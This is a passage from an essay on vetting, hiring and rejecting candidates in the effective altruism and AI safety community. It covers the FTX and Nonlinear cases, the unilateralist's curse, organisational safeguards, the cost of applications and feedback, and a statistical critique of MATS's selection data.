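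How well the leaders handled the warnings is still in dispute. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) reports on an investigation by the law firm Mintz for Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects. Mintz read tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. This doesn't settle whether they should have acted on what they did know. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2024) calls for a public inquiry by outsiders into that wider question. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the charity's board over its handling of the crisis, had also called for one. Robinson, who ran the American arm, doubted that an inquiry would find much more, because the people with useful information had little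 reason to cooperate. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost over $750,000 in legal fees.

### Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a small charity that supports projects on AI risk. Kat Woods, one of its co-founders, wrote the hiring guide with Amber Dawn. In early 2023, Woods and another co-founder asked to spend a week working from a California office for people in the field.

Ben Pace, who had managed admissions there, tells the story in Pace (2023), *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. The referees Woods named were positive or very positive. Someone else strongly advised against the visit, saying that former employees felt taken advantage of but were afraid to come forward. Pace decided that vague, anonymous reports shouldn't be enough to bar anyone, since people could easily abuse such a rule. He let the visitors come and told Woods his concern. On the first day, a second person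 brought him more serious allegations.

Pace then spent 100 to 200 hours investigating. He concluded that two former employees who lived and travelled with the founders had terrible experiences. He alleged that the charity never legally employed them, that they received about $1,000 a month plus living costs, that they depended heavily on the founders for money and company, and that they had good reason to fear retaliation if they complained. Pace warned readers that he had mostly searched for negative information.

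Nonlinear denied most of this. It said it had given one of the two a written contract, had recordings of interviews in which it explained the pay, and had provided a total package worth about $70,000 a year. It also said that the employees had been free to invite friends and family, that one of them had lived apart from the founders for half of her time there, and that Pace had refused to look at its evidence before publishing. *Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023) criticised the investigation's method, comparing it to that of a newspaper that spends months collecting every bad thing anyone will say about effective altruism.

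Nonlinear says it had 21 employees, while Pace knew of about seven, including interns. If all staff had similar conditions, two complaints out of 21 are much less alarming than two out of seven. But according to Pace, the two who complained were the only employees who lived with the founders, so the experience of remote staff may be weak evidence about theirs.

A funder or host can reduce this kind of uncertainty before there is a dispute. It can ask for a list of everyone who has worked for the organisation, with each person's contract and pay records, then call a few former staff that it picks itself. These checks might take a day, and would have settled some of the disagreements about contracts and pay, though not whether the founders had put unfair pressure on anyone.

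References alone were a poor guide in this case. According to Pace, Woods hoped that she and her former employees would avoid saying bad things about one another, but she was advising people not to hire one of them. When people have an understanding like that, an employer can learn little from either praise or silence. A bad reference from one side of a dispute is also hard to interpret without hearing from the other side.

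### Five judges and one candidate

Even careful judges make mistakes, and a person one organisation rejects can apply to another. Suppose five organisations each have a 10% chance of wrongly accepting the same harmful person, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject the person is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one accepts them is 41%. With ten organisations, it would be 65%.

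This is an example of what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. They consider a group of well-meaning people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some are too optimistic. The most optimistic person acts, so the group takes harmful actions more often than its typical member would. The problem gets worse as the number of people who could act increases.

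An organisation could be stricter, but it would then reject more suitable people. To bring the combined risk down from 41% to 10%, each of the five would have to cut its own error rate from 10% to about 2%. The test from the earlier examples accepts 70% of suitable people and 10% of others. If scores follow a normal distribution, raising the pass mark until only 2% of the others pass would reduce the share of suitable people who pass from 70% to about 41%.

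Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should talk to one another and give weight to the group's view. The table shows what happens when the five organisations each use the original test but combine their judgements in different ways.

| Rule | A harmful person gets in | A suitable person gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Any one organisation can accept | 41% | 99.8% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 84% |
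| Any one organisation can block | 0.001% | 17% |

The majority rule does very well because the five judgements are independent. If the organisations talk first and all adopt the most confident person's opinion, they have only one judgement, with a 10% error rate. To keep their judgements independent, they would have to write down their views before comparing them.

The unilateralist's curse matters when one organisation's mistake harms all the others, for instance when a funder backs a founder who wants to do risky biological research, or when a charity gives a donor a prominent public role. In such cases a funder could ask three or four other funders for their own assessments before deciding. Nobody could run ordinary hiring this way, and it would rarely be worth it, because a charity that hires a poor events manager suffers most of the harm itself.

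### When one warning reaches everyone

The last row of the table shows the opposite danger, where every organisation treats one organisation's objection as final, so a suitable person needs five approvals in a row and gets in only 17% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the curse also applies when any one person can spoil something good. In a small field, a rumour can have this effect even if nobody has adopted such a rule. Nonlinear's founders said that false stories had led people to disinvite them from events before they had publicly given their side.

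Serious warnings are often wrong because most people are harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people in a field would do serious harm, and someone raises a warning about half of those 20 and about 3% of the other 980. Then 10 warnings are correct and about 29 are false, so only about a quarter of the people warned about are dangerous. If every organisation excluded everyone warned about, this would stop half of the harmful people and end the careers of about 29 harmless people.

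A second, independent warning makes it much more likely that the person is harmful. If warnings arise independently at the same rates, about 5 of the 20 harmful people and 1 of the 980 others would have two, so about 85% of the people with two warnings would be harmful. But if the second person is only repeating the first, the figure is still a quarter. Anyone who receives a warning should therefore ask how the person giving it knows, and try to speak to whoever saw the events.

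How much risk of serious harm to accept depends on the position. A 25% chance is far too high for someone who will control a charity's bank account, but it might be acceptable for a week's visit to a shared office, where other people are around and the host can end the stay.

Employers could also share facts rather than verdicts. The next employer can judge whether "he missed three reporting deadlines in 2024" matters for its job, but can't do that with only "don't hire him". The record should include who witnessed the problem and how the person responded, and the employer should delete it after a few years. The record should also specify which kind of trust is in doubt, since a researcher who managed people badly may be honest and suit a job with no staff to manage. Sharing anything without the candidate's knowledge raises the same consent problems as informal references.

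CEA's community health team takes reports of harassment and other harmful behaviour and can keep people out of CEA's own events. Effective Ventures also consulted it about candidates for its boards. But the team can't stop another organisation from hiring someone, and attending CEA's conferences doesn't mean someone has passed a background check on their business or their treatment of staff.

After FTX collapsed, one forum user said they had once taken concerns to the team, thinking it was responsible for handling them, and found that it lacked resources. Another replied that they would never have expected the team to judge whether a business was well run. A third guessed that CEA could spend 10 to 60 minutes on each organisation that came to a conference, enough to ask who funds it and whether a few people vouch for it. They thought Nonlinear would have passed this check. Pace's investigation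 took at least 100 times as long, so CEA could never investigate every organisation that thoroughly.

Several people can also each hold part of the relevant information without anyone putting it together. In November 2021 one member of the movement privately estimated a 10% a year risk that FTX would lose its customers' money, though they were thinking of hacking rather than fraud. They told someone else about this and several other worries, and later found that the person had forgotten most of them. An organisation about to rely heavily on a donor or founder should therefore assign one named person to ask around about them, rather than assume someone else has.

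### Safeguards that don't depend on judging character

Suppose 50 people in a field each control a $2 million budget alone, and 2% of people would misuse such a budget. On average, one of the 50 will misuse it and could lose the whole $2 million. Screening that halves the number of dishonest people would cut the expected loss to $1 million. If nobody can spend more than $100,000 before a colleague reviews the accounts, the expected loss falls to $100,000, even without better screening.

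*The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* argues that the movement has undervalued such measures and prefers to discuss philosophy and careers. In 2022, for example, Effective Ventures had two boards, a dozen or so projects and no chief executive. Its trustees spent more time on it than most charity trustees do, but had little for each project. Some projects spent money that Bankman-Fried's foundation had promised but not yet paid. Two of the trustees also held roles at that foundation, although the charity regulator for England and Wales later found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over its grants.

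Robinson reports that the charity has appointed chief executives, hired more experienced finance staff and set rules on when projects can spend money and how much they must keep in reserve. Board members now fill in forms about their investments, gifts and close relationships, and declare any conflict of interest whenever they vote. The charity also checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Its main tool for these checks relies on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, so it can miss people who haven't been caught. Robinson doubts that the new checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX without an expert audit.

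A board is useful only if its members are willing to overrule the people they oversee. Effective Ventures now asks possible trustees to list anything in their past that might cause controversy, calls people who have worked with them, and lets the heads of its projects object. It still wants trustees who know effective altruism, but those people are more likely to have friends or funders in common with the staff. An organisation could fill some seats with outsiders. *Open board recruitment should be a norm* reports that advertising board positions publicly attracted more than 20 people who met the standard, including some its author would never have dared to approach.

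Divided authority means that no one can complete a risky action alone. The person who approves a payment shouldn't also reconcile the bank statements, and a grantmaker shouldn't approve a grant to a housemate. Coefficient Giving usually has one approver per grant, which is quick but protects the foundation only if that person reads the case and feels free to refuse. A funder could have a third person review a random 5% of grants after they are made, so that the review doesn't delay them.

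Probation helps an employer catch poor work, but people tend to behave well during it, and most get real power only later. An employer can instead increase a person's authority in steps, each of which gives evidence about honesty or restraint that no interview could have provided. A new grantmaker might recommend grants for six months, then approve up to $50,000 on their own, then more after someone has reviewed their first ten grants. A new manager might start with one junior employee, and the employer could ask that employee in private how it is going.

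When these limits fail, junior staff are usually the first to notice, and in a small field they have strong reasons to keep quiet. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they wanted to work for its organisations later. A complaint route that leads to the founder's friends is not much use. Effective Ventures now names several contacts, including both a man and a woman, with different degrees of involvement in the community. Staff can also write anonymously to its boards. The charity tells staff that it can't promise complete confidentiality, because an investigation may require revealing who complained. Staff also need a way to complain about the board itself. Effective Ventures revised its separate misconduct policies after allegations of sexual misconduct against one of its board members.

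A charity with five staff can't afford most of this, but it can give everyone a written contract, require two people to approve any payment above a few thousand dollars, and give staff the phone number of a trustee who isn't a friend of the director. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* also produced guidance on raising concerns and on grantmakers' conflicts of interest, which small organisations can adapt instead of writing their own. With these limits, an employer can more safely hire a capable outsider whose motives it isn't sure about.

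## Turning people down without losing them

An employer turns down most of the people it assesses, and the harm done by its wrong rejections depends partly on what those people do next. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects 20 people in a year who could have done good work in the field. If 15% of them give up on the field, the field loses three people. If the employer lowered that share to 10% by handling rejections better, the field would keep one of the three, even though the employer judged no one more accurately. The employer would see little of the benefit itself, since that person would probably work for someone else.

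### What applicants spend

The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS for winter 2026 and got no offer also applied to six other programmes around that time. The seven applications took about 61 hours in total and led to three offers. One offer came from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship, where the form, short recorded answer and hour-long interview took this applicant 3.5 hours altogether. ERA seems to accept an even smaller share of applicants than MATS, so a very selective programme doesn't have to take up days of an applicant's time.

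Applying for jobs can take longer. In *Applying to EA orgs? My thoughts as a new recruiter with AIM* (2025), a recruiter describes applying to 16 organisations and spending over 100 hours on the search before being hired by Ambitious Impact, which runs the Charity Entrepreneurship programme. That is at least six hours per organisation, compared with about 15 in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The recruiter had already held four part-time jobs in the movement and spent two years on a board.

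Some of this effort is duplicated. In *What Happens After the Career Advice* (2026), Anaeli V. describes applying for dozens of operations jobs in six months. In late 2025, at least five AI-related organisations were hiring for similar posts. They asked much the same questions but set different word limits, so Anaeli V. had to keep rewriting the same answers. If 300 people apply for each of five such posts and each form takes half an hour, applicants spend 750 hours in total before anyone takes a test. At least twice, the employer cancelled the post at the end of the process, once after a work trial and once after a final interview.

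### Is a 3.5% chance worth taking?

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator to help people decide. It works roughly like this:

value of applying = P × (F + I − A) + £10 − cost of time

P is the applicant's chance of getting a place. F is the stipend and expenses, I is the value the applicant places on everything else (such as training, contacts and doing good), and A is what they would otherwise earn. The £10 is a token amount for what they learn by applying.

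One of Pivotal's examples is a student who would get £7,500 in stipend and expenses, values the other benefits at £8,000 and would otherwise earn £3,000. A place is therefore worth £12,500 more than the alternative. The student has a 2% chance of getting in and would spend four hours applying, valued at £20 each, so applying is worth 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180. The table shows how this changes with the student's chance and the value of their time.

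| Chance of a place | Time worth £20 an hour | £60 an hour | £100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −£8 | −£168 | −£328 |
| 2% | £180 | £20 | −£140 |
| 3.5% | £368 | £208 | £48 |
| 10% | £1,180 | £1,020 | £860 |

People with good jobs have less to gain. The person in Pivotal's second example would give up £16,000 in pay and values the intangible benefits at £10,000. An ordinary place is worth only £1,500 more to them than staying put. Even with a 10% chance of getting in, they should expect to lose £20 by applying if it takes three hours of their time, valued at £60 an hour. If it takes two hours, they should expect to gain £40.

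The most influential number is often I, which is a guess. If the student valued only the money, the £180 would fall to £20.

A discouraged applicant replied that hardly anyone has a 3.5% chance, because a few applicants have a good chance and most have almost none. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 35 places, and 70 of them have a 40% chance each while the other 930 have a 0.75% chance. On the student's figures, applying is worth about £4,900 to someone in the strong group and £24 to someone in the weak one. If their time were worth £30 an hour instead of £20, people in the weak group would lose by applying, and most of them can't tell which group they are in.

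The same applicant pointed out that time spent on one application often leaves less time for another with better odds. Pivotal answered that people can allow for this when they put a value on their time. It also thought that how people choose to spend the fellowship months matters much more, since those months contain over 100 times as many hours as the application.

At a 3.5% acceptance rate, about 29 people apply for each place, and if each spends three hours applying, together they spend about 86 hours. An extra applicant doesn't create an extra place, so the field gains only if that person is better than whoever they displace. Applying can therefore make sense for each person even when applicants as a group spend too much time on it.

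### Who gives up

Nobody has good figures on how many people leave after a rejection. For *Thank You For Your Time*, Michaels (2024) surveyed 91 high-impact job seekers in 2023, and interviewed 19 people. Of the 84 who described their feelings about the search, 75 (89%) mentioned negative ones, such as stress or hopelessness. For many interviewees, the biggest problem was the lack of useful feedback. They had spent hours on a test and didn't know whether to improve their writing, learn more or meet more people. Several were running out of savings.

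Michaels found her survey respondents mainly through the movement's online groups and careers services. People who had given up and left those groups would not have seen the survey, and people who had found jobs had little reason to answer it. She also had no comparison group, and suspected that looking for work is hard on people everywhere. Her results show that many job seekers were unhappy, but not how many people leave because of rejection.

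A therapist who treats members of the movement argued in *The Cost of Rejection* (2021) that these rejections hurt more than most. Applicants often admire the people who turn them down, believe the work could save lives and have few similar organisations to apply to. The therapist reported that some people had burnt out or left because they felt inadequate. But a therapist mostly meets people who are struggling, and many others may not have been much bothered by similar rejections.

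One of the most detailed accounts of being turned down comes from an applicant to EA Global, CEA's main conference, which people have to apply to attend. She was a physician who had followed effective altruism since 2010 and had run a successful campaign for cage-free eggs at her university. She was turned down three times in 2021 and 2022, and waited four months for the second refusal. She spent two hours on her third application, and a well-connected friend recommended her. When the last refusal came without a reason, her first thought was that the movement no longer cared about animals.

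CEA's organiser replied that she had explained the earlier refusals in an hour-long call and had suggested a smaller conference with a lower bar. She would not discuss the details in public, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was right. CEA also said that it admitted everyone above a fixed standard and had not needed to turn people away for lack of space. That probably made refusals harder to take, because applicants couldn't blame a shortage of places, as a rejected finalist for a single job can.

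The physician was hurt, but she didn't leave. She became active in the New York group and organised a meetup for almost 30 people at an animal advocacy conference.

CEA had looked into the question internally and found a real but fairly small effect on whether rejected people applied again. The physician objected that people can reapply by pasting in their old answers and still feel worse each time. CEA was more worried about people who never apply. One reader had spoken at the 2018 conference and then didn't apply for several years because they assumed CEA wouldn't want them.

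The blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated the loss, using numbers he admitted were made up. If CEA rejected 1,000 people a year, 5% might leave in anger or discouragement, and another 5% might drift away but would have stayed if they had attended. The movement would lose 100 people a year. If each share were actually 0.5%, it would lose 10. The published accounts are compatible with either figure.

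Most people who write about being rejected are still involved enough to want to improve things. In *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), the pseudonymous Ávila listed 12 rejections within the movement, and later added about nine more and three acceptances. Someone with the same record who stopped applying after the twelfth would probably have written nothing. These accounts also can't show how many suitable people were rejected.

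### Shorter first stages and paid tests

The simplest way to reduce the burden of rejection is to ask for less work from people who will probably be rejected. Ávila suggests starting with a short form and asking for more at each stage. Suppose 300 people apply and 30 reach the second stage. If everyone has to do three hours of work at the start, applicants spend 900 hours in total. If the first form takes half an hour and only the 30 do the other two and a half hours, the total is 225. MATS partly does this by leaving interviews and most work tests until mentors review applications.

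But a short form gives the employer less evidence for the round in which it rejects the most people, and it may attract more applications. A reader of Anaeli V.'s proposal described a hiring platform that began with a work test and a short video, which only 47% of people completed. That left fewer applications to review, but Anaeli V. wondered whether the people who dropped out were unmotivated or well qualified and busy. An employer could get some idea from their CVs.

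If tests are paid, rejected candidates still get something for their work. A guest manager at one of the movement's funds thought that funders who pay an organisation's staff costs would probably pay for this too. But in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, a professional with 15 years' experience wrote that a seven-hour test, though paid, had made a job they were excited about much less appealing. Before setting a test, an employer can also confirm that it has the money for the role and still needs it, so that nobody wastes time on a cancelled post.

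### Explaining the decision

CEA's online team gave candidates more feedback the further they got. According to *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online team*, written by a former hiring manager there, people rejected at the first stages learned only the general reason, such as too little relevant experience. People who did a work trial got one or two paragraphs, and finalists got about a page. CEA didn't promise this in every round.

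Giving rejected applicants feedback can take little time. An employer that spends ten minutes on each of 25 people rejected after a test and half an hour on each of four finalists needs a little over six hours. Writing to 270 people rejected on their application forms would take much longer, but the therapist suggests a few standard replies for the common cases. For example, the employer could tell applicants that they met every requirement but someone else suited the job better, or tell them which skill they lacked.

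Employers have several reasons to withhold feedback. Feedback that reveals unlawful discrimination could lead to a legal claim, and rejected candidates may argue. Ben Williamson, who directs recruitment at Ambitious Impact, says most organisations fear that someone will quote written feedback out of context. He recommends that candidates who reach a late stage ask for a 10-to-15-minute call instead.

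Triplebyte, a company that tested software engineers on behalf of employers, gave feedback to everyone who took its technical phone interview. Interviewers wrote frank notes, and a colleague turned them into tactful emails. The company acknowledged in the emails that its process sometimes rejected good people. A former interviewer had never heard of a candidate suing, and had heard from a manager that the vast majority appreciated the feedback. The interviewer wasn't directly involved in sending the emails, so might have missed some complaints, but the example suggests that giving feedback to many candidates is practical.

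It is less clear whether bad feedback is better than none. Michaels found that people appreciated any personal reply, even one that didn't help them much, while silence or a form letter left them slightly hostile to the employer. But many had received only compliments and learned nothing from them. The comment she found most useful came from Charity Entrepreneurship, which told her she hadn't been creative enough in her final interview. She stopped considering founding a charity and was relieved. If the interviewers were wrong, though, the field lost a founder because of that comment. An employer should therefore say how much evidence it has for a criticism, especially one that might lead someone to abandon a career.

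Feedback is most valuable to people in what Williamson calls the "good applicant doom loop". They pass the early stages everywhere, but the same weakness, such as seeming defensive in interviews, gets them rejected at the end, so sending more applications only brings them more tests.

Explaining a decision can also reveal that it was wrong. Williamson's programme rejected one finalist partly for lacking startup experience. In the feedback call, the candidate mentioned having run a small startup, which they had left out of their CV and interview answers.

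### What the letters contain

In 2026 the organiser of a new fellowship in Lisbon collected rejection letters from 26 AI safety organisations. Almost all of them invited people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. That recommendation is little help to the many applicants to advanced fellowships who have already taken BlueDot's courses. A few letters were only a few sentences long and suggested nothing.

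Other organisations sent more specific rejections. ML4Good had seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that invited overqualified applicants to teach and one that put near misses on a waiting list. MATS sent different letters at different stages, and one person who reached the third stage got long feedback, much of it written by a language model, on their work test. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, invited the best applicants it had rejected for one programme to a workshop in Washington at its own expense.

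The organiser recommends at least two rejection letters, one for near misses and one for people who need much more preparation. A near miss who learns that they met the standard can reasonably try again, while one who gets a form letter may conclude that they were never close. This works only if the letter to weaker applicants is honest. In the template for that letter, however, the organiser tells them not to read much into the decision and attributes it to the number of strong applicants. Someone far below the standard could easily conclude that they had nearly got in and spend another 20 hours on the next round. The therapist warns that false encouragement mostly protects the person giving it from discomfort.

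The collection has no record of what recipients do after getting the letters. The better letters are plausible improvements, but there is no evidence yet on how many people such letters keep in the field.

Carelessness is easier to fix. SPAR rejected the person who had applied to seven programmes even though two mentors wanted them, and they got a place only because the mentors wrote to ask what had happened. One research centre invited everyone to the second stage by mistake and withdrew most of the invitations an hour later. Another programme sent a rejection email that showed recipients the names of everyone else it had turned down.

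### Passing candidates on

An employer that can't hire a good finalist may know someone who can. Candidates rejected by CEA's online team got contract work there, as well as grants to work independently or learn new skills after the hiring manager recommended them. One applicant wrote that an encouraging rejection letter was why she still went to a conference the next day, which led to a job at another organisation.

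Referring rejected candidates to other organisations depends on someone making the effort. Anaeli V. always agreed when a form asked to share an application with similar organisations, but never heard from any of them, though another applicant was invited to apply for jobs this way. A recruiter who works for many organisations gets three to five requests a month for names and usually passes on runners-up who have given permission, so candidates who have already impressed the right recruiter benefit most.

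Programmes could also refer applicants they narrowly reject to one another. But they may not trust each other's judgement, and applicants tailor what they write to each programme, so a good application to one may be weak evidence of fit with another. Ávila would share a CV for up to a year, but not test results or assessors' opinions, so that one bad day doesn't count against an applicant everywhere. Sharing only favourable assessments would avoid most of that risk. High Impact Professionals has begun marking people in its directory who were top candidates elsewhere.

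A common application would go further by letting people answer the standard questions once for many employers. The recruiter explored this in 2025 and surveyed several dozen organisations. About 20 would have used it, at least for operations jobs, but they still wanted to run their own application rounds. The recruiter estimated that a common application with some shared testing would save employers 500 to 1,350 hours a year, less than the time needed to run it well.

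That comparison left out applicants' time. If five similar operations posts opened every quarter, applicants would spend 3,000 hours a year on first forms alone, by Anaeli V.'s cautious figures. Halving that would save more hours than the top of the recruiter's range. But an easier form would attract more applications, which employers would have to read.

Shared testing also means that a suitable person who fails the one test has no second chance with another employer. *Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA* (2026) proposes a single competitive application that would admit only as many generalists as there are openings and give each of them a job. This would spare applicants a great deal of work, but it is the most extreme case of the problem. A safer version would store people's answers and let each employer mark them independently.

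### Should unsure people apply?

Many employers tell people to apply even if they doubt they are qualified. An 80,000 Hours staff member defended this in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, arguing that some people underestimate themselves, and that women and people from ethnic minorities are more likely to do so. She also cared more about general strengths such as judgement and organisation than about specific skills that are easy to list in an advertisement. A stricter advertisement might put off some of her favourite candidates.

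Siobhan Ball, the applicant who had started that discussion, was tempted to write the opposite and tell people who weren't confident to save themselves the trouble. Ball later called this an exaggeration, but still thought that people often have good reasons for their doubts and that employers shouldn't second-guess them. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asks how calls for more talent fit with a job market where people with strong credentials can't find a job.

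Both sides are describing real people. But overconfident people also read general invitations, and may be the most likely to act on them. Personal encouragement is easier to target. ERA asks readers to recommend its fellowship to people who would suit it, because a recommendation makes people more likely to apply even if they already know about it.

The therapist suggests telling applicants both that a post is very competitive and that people are bad at judging themselves. Ávila wants employers to go further and publish the backgrounds of successful applicants, because some employers claim to have no degree requirements but mostly hire people with PhDs. A reader warned that figures on who was hired can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people apply and an employer hires 20, 11 of whom have PhDs. If 550 of the applicants had PhDs, people with and without one had the same 2% chance. If only 110 did, 10%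 of them were hired, compared with about 1% of everyone else. Employers would need to publish both success rates to show whether applicants with PhDs were more likely to be hired.

Even those rates could discourage people who should apply. PhDs may be common among people who can do independent research, but someone who can do it without a PhD may have just as good a chance. It would be more useful to publish how many applicants met the listed requirements and how many of those got an offer, along with the hours each stage takes and any visa restrictions.

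How freely an employer should encourage people to apply depends mainly on how much work it asks for at the start. The student in Pivotal's example would spend about £7 worth of time on a 20-minute first form. Even leaving out the £10 for what they learn, applying would be worthwhile if their chance of success were above about 1 in 1,900. An employer with a form like that can reasonably invite everyone who is unsure to apply. If it wants four hours of work before it considers anyone, it should first tell people plainly who is likely to get through.

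## Checking whether the selection works

An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but almost never how those it rejected would have performed. In the earlier imagined example, 100 people applied for a job and 16 passed a test, 7 of them suited to the work. Suppose the employer hires all 16. A year later it knows that 7 did well and 9 didn't, but its records would be the same whether 10 or 40 of the 100 applicants were suited. If 10 were, the test found most of them. If 40 were, it passed 7 of those 40 and 9 of the other 60, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

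Occasional accounts show that employers turn away capable people, but not how often. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Beth Barnes recalls that she probably scored below the usual threshold on the coding test for a machine learning bootcamp. She got in anyway and found that she wasn't much slower than people with a reputation for coding well. She later ran the evaluations project that became METR. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, has said that many of the applicants it rejects are "very proficient researchers or engineers".

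### How a good score can look useless

An employer can at least check whether the people it hired with higher scores did better than those with lower ones. Range restriction makes this check misleading, because the people hired all have fairly similar scores. Suppose a score correlates 0.5 with performance among all applicants, both follow a normal distribution, and the employer admits the top 10% by score. The correlation among the people admitted is

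r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the whole pool and u is the standard deviation of scores among those admitted, as a share of the standard deviation in the whole pool. For the top 10%, u is 0.41, so r′ is 0.23.

The table also gives the rough chance that the employer would find no correlation, or a negative one, by bad luck.

| Admitted | Correlation among them | Chance of finding zero or less with 15 people | With 60 people |
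|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Top half | 0.33 | 12% | under 1% |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | 21% | 4% |
| Top 3% | 0.20 | 24% | 7% |

The score in this example is very useful, since the top 10% of scorers perform on average 0.88 standard deviations better than the average applicant. But an employer that checked it on 15 hires would have about a one in five chance of finding no sign that it works, and might then stop using it.

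### What MATS found in its own records

The most detailed check in this field is a set of 31 analyses of MATS's selection, dated 10 May 2026, with an overview by MATS (2026). They cover cohorts 6 to 10, the last of which started in summer 2026. The analyses are unsigned, but they use applications, mentors' ratings and other internal records with names removed, so MATS presumably supplied the data. The method notes mention "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did much of the work. MATS doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the results.

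The text of a study sometimes contradicts its tables. For instance, the text of MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* puts the share of variance explained below 25% in every cohort, but the table gives 34% for one cohort and 26% for another. The figures below come from the tables.

The evidence on performance comes from the cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors marked each fellow on skill in the research area, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS averaged the four marks and compared the result with what it knew about the fellow at the application stage. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looks separately at a coding test made by the company CodeSignal.

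| | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in mentors' ratings explained by application features | 8% (57 fellows) | 34% (67) | 26% (55) |
| Pairs in which an admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a rejected one | 71% | 70% | 78% |
| Correlation between coding score and mentors' ratings | −0.11 (57 fellows) | −0.18 (70) | 0.02 (71) |

The overview concludes that selecting people from their applications is "fundamentally noisy". But explaining 25% of the variance is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5, which is higher than the average for structured interviews. By that standard, the results for cohorts 8 and 9 look good.

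These shares are probably too high. A formula with several inputs, fitted to about 60 people, always explains some of the variance by chance. If MATS used nine inputs for cohorts 8 and 9, as its description suggests, chance alone would explain about 14% and 17%. The usual correction lowers the shares to roughly 24% and 12% for those cohorts, and to almost nothing for cohort 7. Range restriction, however, lowers the shares, because the formula could be fitted only to people who had already got in.

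The features for cohort 7 were the coding score, education and a count of relevant skills. From cohort 8, they also included reviewers' marks for research independence, publication record, technical ability and motivation. The improvement after cohort 7 may mean a reviewer's reading of an application is more informative than a coding score and a degree, although no single feature was a strong predictor in every cohort.

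### Whether to drop the coding test

The overview recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight, because the test helped decide who got in but didn't predict mentors' ratings of the fellows. One objection is range restriction, since only admitted applicants were rated. Applicants with weak coding scores usually got in because of some other strength, such as good papers, so the weaker coders among the fellows will tend to be stronger in other ways, which hides any benefit of coding well.

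The table implies that the coding score correlated about 0.45 with whatever decided admission. If 12% of applicants got in and the admission decision as a whole correlated 0.4 with later performance, then a coding score that correlated 0.2 with performance among all applicants would correlate only about 0.06 among fellows.

The average correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a margin of error from −0.23 to 0.05. On the same assumptions, the correlation among all applicants is between −0.05 and 0.2, and most likely about 0.07. So even after allowing for range restriction, the test is a poor way to rank people. MATS could still have reason to keep a low minimum score, since few very weak coders are likely to have got in and their results would barely affect these averages.

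The summer 2026 round also supports reducing the test's weight. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* compares the main application score with and without the coding score for 676 people. When an applicant whom mentors ranked was paired with one they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher score in 68% of pairs using the main score alone and 69% with the coding score added.

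But mentors also wanted several of the people MATS had advanced only because of an excellent coding score, so the test may be more useful for finding good candidates with unimpressive applications than for rejecting anyone. MATS has kept a coding assessment for at least some winter 2027 applicants.

### What a mentor's rating measures

All of this assumes that mentors' ratings measure performance well. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* gives reason to doubt that, because the four marks overlap heavily. In cohorts 6 to 9, a single underlying score explained between 60% and 69% of the variation in the marks, compared with at most about 25% if they were unrelated.

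MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor with a good overall impression of a fellow gives high marks for everything. But good researchers may really learn more about AI safety and care more about it, and one mentor's marks can't separate the two explanations. A second person could help by marking the fellow's code or paper without knowing who wrote it. If those marks agreed with the mentor's mark for carrying out research, but not with the mark for commitment, the four marks would be measuring different things.

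A halo effect in the mentors' marks would also weaken the case against the coding test. Scores on the test had a slightly negative correlation with the mark for carrying out research in all three cohorts (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04). But if that mark mostly reflects how much the mentor liked working with someone, good coders may still have run better experiments.

The ratings have other weaknesses. Mentors choose their own fellows, so giving a low mark partly means admitting they chose badly. Some mentors also mark more generously than others, so one mentor's 7 may be as good as another's 9. Marks also bunch near the top. When MATS asked mentors in summer 2023 how keen they were for their fellows to continue their research, 94% of fellows got at least 7 out of 10.

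Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from cohort 6 to cohort 9, even though MATS began to review some applications centrally in cohort 9. According to the overview, this means that changing the selection process won't improve fellows much, because the quality of the applicants limits how good the fellows can be. But mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect from MATS, in which case a better cohort would get the same ratings as a worse one.

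MATS also has reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these grades with mentors' ratings and finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. The grades were also almost uncorrelated with whether fellows later published anything. MATS concludes that mentors' ratings are the better measure, but the low correlations between the two don't show which one is wrong. Mentors saw far more of the fellows' work than reviewers did, but they also had more reason to be kind.

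### Referees, papers and second attempts

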